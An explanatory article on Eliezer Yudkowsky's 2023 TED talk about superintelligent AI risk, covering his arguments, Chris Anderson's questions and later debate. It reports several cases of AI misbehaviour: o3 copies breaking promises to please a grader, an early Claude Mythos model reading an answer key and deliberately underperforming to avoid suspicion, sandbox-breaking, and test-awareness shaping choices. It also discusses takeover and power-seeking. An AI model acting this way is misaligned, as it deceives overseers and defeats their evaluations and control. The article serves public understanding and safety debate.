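# Eliezer Yudkowsky's TED 2023 talk "Will superintelligent AI end the world?" and its reception

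## How the talk came about and what it said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, gave the talk "Will superintelligent AI end the world?" at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2023. TED holds a large conference each spring and releases recordings of its short talks online. Yudkowsky argued for six minutes that companies were on course to build AI smarter than humanity, that this would probably kill everyone, and that governments should ban the largest AI projects by international agreement. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then questioned him on stage for about four minutes. TED published the recording on 11 July 2023.

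### Yudkowsky and the terms he uses

Yudkowsky was 43 when he gave the talk. He left school in the eighth grade because of ill health and taught himself, attending neither high school nor college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The institute originally aimed to make advanced AI arrive sooner, but Yudkowsky came to think that such an AI might endanger everyone, and the institute turned to that problem instead. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California. In a podcast conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"* (2018), he called himself a decision theorist, meaning someone who studies how an agent ought to choose.

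Many people know Yudkowsky from his several hundred essays on reasoning, his very long Harry Potter fan novel, and LessWrong, the discussion forum he started in 2009. Readers there later examined this talk in detail. His work also influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to treat the alignment of superhuman AI as a technical problem, and says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency." In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff explained that public communication and policy had become their top priority because they had grown more pessimistic about solving the problem in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. MIRI announced this shift away from research in January 2024, but it dates from 2023, the year of the TED talk.

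Four terms come up constantly in what follows.

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, which nobody sets by hand. A *training run* is the long computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. For the largest models, it uses thousands of specialised chips, called GPUs, in big datacenters, which is why people who want to restrict AI often talk about chips and datacenters.

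*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means an AI that can do the full range of mental work that humans can do. In *The TED AI Conference*, Topol quotes a nearly identical definition from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who calls it "a system that can do all the cognitive tasks that people can do." A *superintelligence* far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Yudkowsky used the term AGI only once in the talk. He was afraid of superintelligence, something "smarter than humanity".

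*Alignment* is the problem of making a powerful AI want, and do, what is good for people. On stage, Yudkowsky described the less demanding goal of shaping an artificial mind's preferences and behaviour so "that it does not kill everyone."

### March 2023

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Within about two weeks, a public campaign was under way to stop anyone from training a stronger model.

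The campaign took the form of an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. The signatories said they did not want a pause in AI development in general, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had.

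Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. The Decoder reported that the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who spoke in the same TED session as Yudkowsky a few weeks later. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures in its report on Yudkowsky's reply. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by 5 May, and the count has since passed 31,000.

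Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought a six-month pause was too little. He said so at the end of March in a TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman AI safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could easily take half that long. Six months would be far too short, and he argued that nobody would be left alive to learn from a failure with superhuman AI.

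So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He preferred to exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology, but was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use in a training run, then lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would back these rules with the threat of force, including airstrikes on datacenters. The airstrikes became the most notorious part of the article, and Anderson later raised them on stage.

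The TIME article reached well beyond the subject's usual readers. A reporter brought it up at a White House press briefing, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos began following Yudkowsky on Twitter. The article also resembles an early draft of the talk. In both, Yudkowsky argues that a six-month pause is not enough, that there would be no second try, that GPUs should be tracked, and that people outside the industry see the point faster than people inside it. He described the ban over several paragraphs in the article but in one long sentence in Vancouver, where he introduced it as his "best bad take."

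### The session in Vancouver

TED2023 ran from 17 to 21 April under the theme "Possibility", with about 1,800 people attending. According to *TED, AI, and the test of time* (Marcus, 2024), it was the first year AI was a central focus of the conference. Anderson told the audience that AI was as significant as the arrival of the internet.

Most of the AI talks came in one morning session with six speakers, almost certainly on Tuesday 18 April. Yudkowsky posted about his talk that day, although Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) describes the audience answering questions about AI on Tuesday and then refers to "Monday's talks". Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) gives the running order.

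Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke first and demonstrated ChatGPT. It proposed a meal, produced a picture of it, filled a shopping list with the grocery service Instacart and posted a tweet about the result. Brockman also had it analyse a spreadsheet of more than 167,000 AI papers. Anderson then asked him why there wasn't "just a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging" as the models grew. Brockman defended releasing the technology to the public early. He said that OpenAI had feared people would use it for political misinformation, but that the main abuse had turned out to be Viagra spam.

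Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called current systems "shockingly stupid" about common sense and human values. She doubted that making them bigger would help, comparing it to trying to reach the moon by making the tallest building in the world taller one inch at a time. Marcus, who spoke next, warned about misinformation and called for a neutral, international nonprofit to oversee AI. He also wanted researchers to combine the statistical methods behind ChatGPT with more trustworthy systems based on logic.

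Yudkowsky spoke fourth. After him, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argued that the United States and its allies had to put AI to military use faster than their adversaries. Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, closed the morning by presenting a tutor built on GPT-4.

Choi and Marcus had just told the audience that current AI systems were unreliable and in some ways dim. Yudkowsky then argued that their successors would outthink humans. The claims are compatible, since his was about machines that did not yet exist, but he did not explain this in his six minutes. Wang then urged the audience towards something close to the arms race that Yudkowsky had called foolish in TIME.

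### The invitation

Yudkowsky was not on the original program. He opened the talk by joking that AI was moving so quickly that he had been invited to Vancouver only on Friday, which must have been 14 April, four days before he spoke. In MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, an attendee reports Anderson telling the hall that the next speaker had been invited "just days before" to add a more urgent voice to the discussion. Cool Hunting also describes "a very late add." Only the investor's blog VC Cafe (2023) differs, putting the invitation a week before the conference. Its author was writing a couple of weeks after getting home, while Yudkowsky was speaking to an audience that included the people who had invited him, so his account seems more reliable.

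The talk's format reflected the short notice. Yudkowsky used no slides, and VC Cafe recalls that he read the text from his phone. Anderson afterwards asked how an AI could do such harm, why it would want to, and how far Yudkowsky would go to prevent it.

### What he said

After the remark about Friday, Yudkowsky said that he had worked on alignment since 2001 and had "more or less founded the field". He had tried to start early so that there would be less of a rush later, and considered himself to have failed. He said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and that developers nudge enormous tables of numbers towards better performance until, inexplicably, they work. He predicted that a company doing this would at some point produce something smarter than humanity. He could not say when, but his "wild guess" was that it would take between zero and two more breakthroughs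 the size of the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models rest. Some people had hopeful ideas about how this could go well, he said, but none of these ideas had scientific consensus behind it, and there was nothing like an engineering plan for survival that he could even criticise. With more time he would have explained why training an AI on people's approval does not produce a mind that wants good things once it is smarter than its trainers, and he referred the audience to "List of Lethalities", his long essay on the subject. He did not think they needed to accept his detailed predictions, only to expect that the first really critical attempt would not go well.

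He himself predicted that humanity would face something smarter than itself that wanted nothing humans value. He could not say how the conflict would go, just as he could predict that the chess program Stockfish would beat someone but not which moves it would play. He expected it to use some quick and reliable method rather than robot armies. He thought people could solve alignment with unlimited time and retries, but a failed attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. He said that humanity was not taking the problem nearly seriously enough, that some of those leading the work had spent a decade joking about the danger, and that a six-month moratorium would not close the gap. If people really went ahead, he said, everyone would die. He had no realistic plan. The best he could suggest was an international coalition to ban large training runs, whose members would have to be willing to enforce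 the ban against non-members, and he did not expect this to happen. He said he was speaking anyway because it was not his place to decide for humanity that it would choose to die, and so leave it unwarned. He had heard that people outside the technology industry were grasping the danger faster than those inside it, and he closed by saying that "maybe humanity wakes up one morning and decides to live."

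### The wording and the recording

Quotations from the speech vary somewhat between sources. Readers on internet forums made the most widely circulated transcripts, one by running the speech through the speech-recognition program Whisper and another by tidying YouTube's automatic captions of the questions. These transcripts convey the meaning but contain errors. For example, the captions refer to the "strange and scrutable" things an AI might want, where Yudkowsky surely said "inscrutable".

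Reporters in the hall were looser. Cool Hunting has him asking for "gravitas" where the transcript has "seriousness", and MediaPost has him concluding "I think we all end up dead", a sentence that does not appear in the transcript at all. These hardly matter. A more consequential change is in House of Beautiful Business' *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, where Yudkowsky simply declares: "We're all going to die." In the transcript there is an "if" in front of that, and the "if" is the whole reason for giving a warning. (In fairness to the reporter, Yudkowsky also said, less than a minute later, that he expected "that we all just die." The flat version is not far from what he believed. It just isn't what he said in that sentence.)

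At first the talk was behind a paywall on TED's conference site. In early May, a YouTube channel belonging to a TEDx group in India posted it publicly, probably by mistake. Independent organisers run local TEDx events under licence from TED, and this group had no evident connection with the Vancouver conference. Yudkowsky remarked on Twitter that a TEDx account had posted his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" early. On 7 May, bayesed (2023), a LessWrong user, shared the link in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, under the rather unfitting subtitle "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence".

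The video soon went private, though a copy stayed up on a file-sharing site. Several LessWrong readers had already mistaken it for a TEDx talk, and others worried that the public would do the same and take it less seriously than a main-stage talk. A good part of the forum discussion dates from May, two months before the official release made the talk widely available. TED published that version on its website and YouTube on 11 July, twelve weeks after the event, and lists it at 10 minutes 32 seconds, including Anderson's questions.

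## The argument of the six-minute speech

The speech runs to just over a thousand words. Yudkowsky gave reasons for only some of his claims. For the most technical claim, about how companies train AI, he relied on "List of Lethalities", his essay of some forty numbered points. He published it in June 2022, and MIRI now hosts a later, edited version. Assessing the speech requires reading the essay as well.

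### What nobody understands, and how close it is

Yudkowsky called AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers" (huge tables of decimals). He did not argue for this on stage, and he hardly needed to, because in 2023 no researcher could tell from those tables why a model had given a particular answer.

The tables are part of a transformer, which turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. In each layer, the model compares a word's list with the lists for the words before it and mixes in information from each according to how much it matters. In "Anna dropped the vase because it was slippery", this step can carry information about the vase into the list for "it". A second step then transforms each list separately. After dozens of such layers, the model produces a probability for every possible next word. Earlier designs processed text one word at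 a time, but a transformer in training processes all the words at once, which suits GPUs and made training on much of the internet practical. Engineers know exactly what simple arithmetic each step performs, but they don't know what the billions of trained numbers do together.

Interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally, has made some progress. One tool is the probe, a simple statistical test for whether a model's internal numbers carry a particular piece of information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews several results on Anthropic's Claude models. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training tasks that were easier to cheat on from harder ones. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the process that scored its answers, its behaviour changed and its scores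 fell, so the representation was influencing what it did. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found internal signs of attention to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

So "nobody understands" is too strong for 2026. Researchers can sometimes answer specific questions about a model by examining its internals. But Yudkowsky set a harder test in "List of Lethalities". He wants to know "So was it planning how to kill us or not?", and he doubts that a partial picture of a network's workings will settle it. He adds that catching a weak system plotting would not tell anyone how to build a strong one that doesn't plot. Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. None of the results above meets Yudkowsky's test, and a probe finds only what a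 researcher thought to look for.

After complaining that AI systems are opaque, Yudkowsky offered a "wild guess" that zero to two more transformer-sized breakthroughs would be enough to produce superintelligent AI. Choi had raised the obvious objection that same morning, arguing that bigger models would still lack common sense. Many people agreed with her. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years earlier people were mocking the best models because they could not reliably multiply.

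Those models' successors reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and estimates the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each.

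Mathematics is not common sense, and Choi's objection still holds in a narrower form. Models are now strongest where a computer or an expert can check the answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. (Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, with looser and tighter safeguards respectively.) Anthropic's own biology trials found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and cites METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Faster research should bring any missing breakthroughs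 sooner.

The best candidate since 2023 for one of Yudkowsky's breakthroughs is the use of reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever scored well. Someone impressed by the results could call this an advance on the scale of the transformer, while someone else could point out that the models are still transformers and that reinforcement learning is decades old. Nobody has a unit for the size of a breakthrough, so the answer is a matter of judgement, which makes Yudkowsky's guess very hard to refute. The guess also has no date attached, and only a third transformer-sized advance without superintelligence would prove it wrong. Its general idea, that existing methods were already most of the way to superintelligence, looks a good deal more plausible than it did when he gave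 the talk.

### Training on approval

On stage, Yudkowsky only asserted that approval training would not make an AI want good things. The argument is in the essay.

In approval training, people or other AI models rate a model's answers, and gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Yudkowsky objects that human raters make systematic errors. A model that perfectly learns what they approve of also learns those errors.

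Suppose a rater judges answers to 1,000 questions, has false beliefs about 50 of them, and approves only answers that agree with her. An honest model that answers every question correctly gets 950 approvals. A model that gives whatever answer she will approve gets all 1,000, including 50 for false answers. Gradient descent favours the higher score. Both models give the same answers to the other 950 questions, so those questions don't offset the second model's advantage.

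The example only works if the rater's errors are predictable. If she got 50 questions wrong at random, no model could know where to flatter her, and aiming to please would score no higher than honesty. The model also has to be good enough to notice where she goes wrong. A weak model gains nothing by trying, so the problem grows with ability. A perfect rater would remove the incentive to flatter, but she would not solve the whole problem, because both models would score 1,000 and nobody could tell from her ratings which one she had.

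Yudkowsky bases this on a more general argument. Training corrects a model's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but a goal that merely happens to fit the training examples causes no errors until the situation changes. His example is human evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for leaving descendants, yet produced a species that invented contraception. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over better than its good behaviour once it moves far outside its training distribution, the range of situations covered in training.

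The comparison with evolution is open to challenge because natural selection could act only on genes, whereas developers adjust the numbers in the network directly, choose what it is trained on, and can add new examples when they spot a fault. They also start from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. Yudkowsky expected part of this reply. He answers that evolution is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and that it would be rash to ignore it. That is a fair reason to consider evolution, but a single case is weak evidence for near-certainty.

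Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI have now produced better evidence on whether training makes models aim for a high score. A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so they tested cases where the two wanted different things. They took four copies of OpenAI's model o3, saved from early to late in a capability training run that included no safety training. They then trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about who preferred what. One version learned that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and another learned the opposite. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. If a model used whichever quotation marks the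 grader supposedly liked, it was following the grader.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew from the early copies to the late ones. Much less changed over the run when the researchers tested conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law.

They then tested honesty in the same way. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and breaking the promise let it finish the job. The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early copy's figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. In one transcript, the late copy wrote "This is explicit deception" and continued.

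This experiment supports one step in Yudkowsky's argument, that training on scores can produce a system that optimizes for the score instead of the purpose behind it. But it was a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The grading was automated rather than done by a person pressing a button, though Yudkowsky did mention AI systems as judges in the speech. o3 is also far from being smarter than the people who train it, so the experiment can't show what goals a superintelligence would have.

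It is even slightly at odds with "List of Lethalities", where Yudkowsky argues that training on a target does not make an AI represent that target internally and pursue it. The late copies of o3 look as if they had learned to represent and pursue the grader's approval. An AI that wants approval would pose a different danger from one with incomprehensible goals, and perhaps a more manageable one while people still control the ratings. Yudkowsky covers this case too, arguing that such an AI could also get its reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. But Højmark and colleagues cannot make the distinction that would matter most for a superintelligence, between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining.

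### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued briefly that science normally advances by trial and error, but that there would be no second chance if the first critical try failed. The first critical try is the first time an AI is capable enough that a failure could not be undone.

In "List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people could then build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His standard for success is low enough that he would accept an AI that performed some world-changing task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

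In the abstract, Yudkowsky's claim that people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone is close to a truism. The disagreement is about his passing remark that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous would be "meaningfully different" from weaker ones. If it isn't, developers can learn from hundreds of tries with weaker systems before the critical one.

Many people at AI companies take roughly that view, and they can point to progress. Anthropic ran its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened, and recorded how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Developers saw a fault in a system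 too weak to do irreversible harm, and a later, more capable system showed far less of it. The first reason given in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for thinking severe hidden misalignment unlikely is the company's record with earlier models. Yet among the limitations of its case, Anthropic also lists Yudkowsky's premise, the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale."

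The low figure is also weakened by the model's awareness of tests. Pogorelec notes that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. In Anthropic's automated audits, investigators using interpretability tools found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% reflects better conduct and how much reflects better recognition of tests. Noticing a test is harmless if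 the model behaves as it would have anyway, but Yudkowsky was warning about a model that behaves well because it has noticed.

Experience with weaker systems can also raise estimates of risk. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts "low" for Mythos 5.2 too, but thinks such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes".

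Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many alignment problems will appear in time. He guesses that one of them, an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers, would appear midway through the sequence, leaving half the problems still to come. He expected this sort of deception "at the superintelligent level", but a crude form appeared much sooner. An early Claude Mythos model accessed an answer key without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by Højmark and colleagues. Researchers can therefore study the behaviour while it is still harmless, which is better than Yudkowsky feared. His estimate that half the problems would remain is based only on his guess about the midpoint.

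Yudkowsky has a better argument than the calculation. Some choices arise only for a system that really could overpower its makers. Developers can simulate such a choice for a weaker model, but they can't give it the real option, and a model capable enough to be a concern may notice the difference. More testing of weak systems does not obviously solve this problem, even if the tests go well.

### Stockfish

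Yudkowsky answered the obvious question of how AI might kill everyone by comparing such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program. He could predict that Stockfish would win a game without knowing what moves it would make.

Chess players can put a number on this. The Elo system turns a difference in rating into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player rated *D* points below the opponent, the expected score is

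E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and engine rating lists put Stockfish at around 3,600, though the two scales match only roughly because engines mostly play each other. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)), or about 1%, which over a hundred games is a result such as two draws and 98 losses. A decent club player 2,000 points behind would score about one point in a hundred thousand games. Nobody could predict what Stockfish would play on move 20 of any of these games, but that is no reason to doubt the result, so the reasoning holds.

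Chess gives both sides the same pieces, but humanity would start with nearly everything against a superintelligent AI, including the power stations, the chip factories, the armies and eight billion people. Engines sometimes play without some of their pieces, which tests whether extra material can make up for weaker play. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. The extra knight more than made up for Smerdon's rating, which was hundreds of points lower than Komodo's.

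A head start effectively narrows the rating gap. If humanity's resources were worth 600 points against an opponent 800 points stronger, the gap would shrink to 200 and humanity's expected score would be 24%. If they were worth 800, the match would be even. Nobody knows how large the gap or the head start would be in a conflict with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's confidence depends on the gap being so large that no plausible head start matters, and the chess comparison illustrates that belief but doesn't support it.

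Odds chess has since become more favourable to his argument. Programmers trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games without a knight. The engine had become better at playing without the knight, and the humans had less time to think. Outside chess, humans may also give AI systems some of the advantages they hold over them. Earlier that morning, Brockman had shown the same audience ChatGPT filling a shopping basket and posting to Twitter, and companies have since connected much more capable models to many more services.

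Chess, however, favors pure thought. All the information is on the board, and a player never has to run an experiment or wait for a factory. A superintelligence acting in the world would need to do both, and each would take time and risk discovery. The real disagreement is probably about how much thinking can replace experiment, which the Stockfish example doesn't settle.

Stockfish also plays to win because its programmers built it to. The comparison assumes the AI is already an opponent, and Anderson's questions turned to how it would become one.

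## Chris Anderson's questions and the proposed ban

Before asking about an AI's motives, Anderson asked for one or two examples of how it might get beyond the internet and start commanding resources in the physical world. He said it would have to do this to destroy humanity.

### How an AI could do it

Yudkowsky first explained why he couldn't give a proper answer. He asked the audience to imagine people in the 11th century receiving the plans for an air conditioner. They might build it and still be surprised when it blew cold air. An air conditioner compresses a fluid, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand and become very cold. The builders could follow every instruction without knowing how pressure and temperature are related. In the same way, a superintelligence could use facts about nature that humans don't know, and people might read its whole plan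 without seeing what it would do.

Yudkowsky's analogy of sending an air conditioner design to the 11th century goes further than the Stockfish comparison, because a chess program at least plays by rules its opponent knows. But the choice of century favors his argument. People then knew almost nothing about heat, whereas physicists today know the laws of ordinary matter extremely well. They mostly don't know how those laws play out in complicated things like cells and brains, which is where Yudkowsky drew his examples. The 11th-century builders would also have needed copper tubing, airtight seals and a motor. Yudkowsky assumed they could build the device, although Anderson had more or less asked about getting things built.

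The first possibility Yudkowsky sketched was persuasion. Nobody fully understands the brain, so it may have weaknesses that a smarter mind could exploit. An AI might also engineer biology, for instance an infection that made people easier to persuade, or build tiny machines from materials tougher than biological ones. A protein is a long chain held in its working shape mostly by weak attractions, which Yudkowsky called "static cling". In diamond, every atom shares electrons with its neighbours, and these covalent bonds are much harder to break. Weak bonds also have an advantage, because they let proteins flex and assemble themselves in warm water.

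Yudkowsky cited design work on artificial red blood cells that would hold a hundred times as much oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels as evidence that there was "lots of room above biology". He remembered the design roughly right. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, worked it out in 1995 and 1996 and named it the respirocyte. It is a sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across that would store gas at up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. In a study published in 1998, Freitas calculated that it would hold 236 times as much oxygen as natural red cells for the same volume, so Yudkowsky's figure was too low. In *Respirocytes*, Freitas (2002) lists sapphire as a possible material for such devices but specifies a diamond-like material for the tanks. By his numbers, a respirocyte would hold about 1.5 billion oxygen molecules, compared with 1.1 billion for a natural cell nearly eight times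 as wide.

Building a respirocyte would require placing 18 billion atoms precisely. Freitas guessed in 2002 that such construction might become possible in 10 to 30 years, and nobody has built a respirocyte yet. An untested design is some evidence that physics allows machines better than cells at particular jobs, but we can infer very little from it about how quickly an AI could make them.

Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for rented GPUs, argued in 2023 that there is much less room to improve on biology than Yudkowsky thinks. Living cells, he says, already work close to the minimum energy that physics allows, for instance when they copy DNA. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky misunderstood what synapses do, and that the brain is close to as efficient as any conventional computer could be. If so,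 an AI could not become vastly smarter in a few days by redesigning its own hardware, and its microscopic machines would not use much less energy than bacteria.

The two claims overlap less than they seem to. A respirocyte stores oxygen better than a red cell, and Cannell's argument about energy doesn't rule that out. An AI also doesn't have to be efficient to be dangerous. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large datacenter can use tens of millions of times as much. Cannell replies that the hardware and power requirements still become unmanageable. If matching one brain takes ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts, then ten billion brains would take 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, about five times the power that all of humanity uses. But ten billion is a very demanding target. On the same assumptions, a million tireless experts would need ten million GPUs and 10 gigawatts, which is on the scale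 of what AI companies now plan to build.

Cannell has a good argument against an overnight leap to godlike technology but a weaker one against the danger in general, and he accepts this. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 5% to 10% and thought an AI could kill much of humanity with biological weapons, though he expected a slower process in which people lose out economically.

Yudkowsky didn't really answer Anderson's question about how an AI would get hold of things in the real world. He mostly described what it might make once it had them. Only persuasion answers the question, since an AI that can persuade people can get them to act for it. The best answer would probably have been the dullest one, that people would connect the AI to the world themselves, as Brockman had done on the same stage that morning. Anderson tried again, asking how this was "really a likely pathway". Yudkowsky asked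 which part he meant and joked that AIs being smarter than him was certainly likely, and Anderson moved on to motives.

### Why it would want to

Anderson asked why AIs would go in that direction, since they don't feel envy, jealousy or anger. Yudkowsky replied that almost any of the strange things an AI might end up wanting would lead there. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

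Yudkowsky's example was an AI that wants to make tiny molecular squiggles. Such an AI could be dangerous even if squiggles were only part of its goal, as long as more were always better. Suppose an AI scores up to 99 points for how well people are doing, plus a thousandth of a point for every tonne of matter it turns into squiggles. While it is weak, helping people is by far the best way to score, so it looks like an excellent servant. Once people are doing as well as they can, it can only gain more points by making squiggles. Beyond 99,000 tonnes, squiggles earn more points than human welfare ever could, and the Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes.

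The example works only if the AI keeps earning points for making more squiggles. If squiggles could never earn more than one point in total, the AI would never sacrifice people for them, because it would lose 99 points to gain one. Yudkowsky compared the AI's appetite to the human wish for more and more galaxies full of happy people. Some people want that, but many human wants level off, and he didn't explain on stage why an AI's wouldn't.

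Yudkowsky gave three ways a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. It might do so as a side effect of using more and more material or, similarly, of using up all the chemical energy on Earth. It might also kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence that would compete with it. That would give it a reason to act long before it ran short of anything.

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, published an objection to this kind of argument on 5 July, six days before TED released the talk. He summarises the argument fairly. An AI told to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and more money and computing power would make it slightly more likely to succeed. But Crawford thinks this becomes dangerous only under extreme optimisation, where the AI keeps pursuing the tiniest improvements no matter what they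 require. In his example, from the alignment wiki Arbital, a machine built to keep a button pressed uses up the mass and energy of another star to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. He argues that nobody would profit from building such a machine, because customers will want AI that takes return on investment into account, and building fortresses around a button is a terrible investment.

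He also found the evidence weak. In one OpenAI experiment, simulated players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to lock away ramps and boxes, which some people read as a sign of power-seeking. The players did this only after their opponents had started using the ramps against them. Outside testers had found an early version of GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

Mowshowitz replied about a week later. He thought Crawford had explained very well why an AI would seek power and then announced that it wouldn't. He argued that an AI that understands return on investment will seek power whenever the return is positive. In 2023 it mostly wasn't, because the models weren't capable enough, but he expected that to change. He also argued that adding leftover money to the AI's goal only gives it something else to maximise. As a former professional game player, he denied that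 extreme optimisation is strange, because people do it whenever somebody rewards it and it works better than a more relaxed approach. He conceded that nobody had yet made the strongest or most formal case for power-seeking.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about investment. A return counts only the costs that the investor pays, so it leaves out harm to everyone else unless the investor has to pay for it. He is less fair about GPT-4. He complains that Crawford dismissed the evidence because the model's attempts failed, but the passage Crawford quotes is about what GPT-4 could do, which is little evidence of what it would do if left alone.

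In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad grants that money would help him with many things, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. He thinks the usual arguments support the modest claims, while the case for extinction needs the extreme one. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales likewise guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions.

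Thorstad then asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky doesn't doubt that a capable AI can work out what people consider wrong. He doubts that training makes it care. The late copy of o3 in the experiment on graders described its own behaviour as deception and carried on. (That model was pursuing a score, which is still a long way from pursuing power over anyone.)

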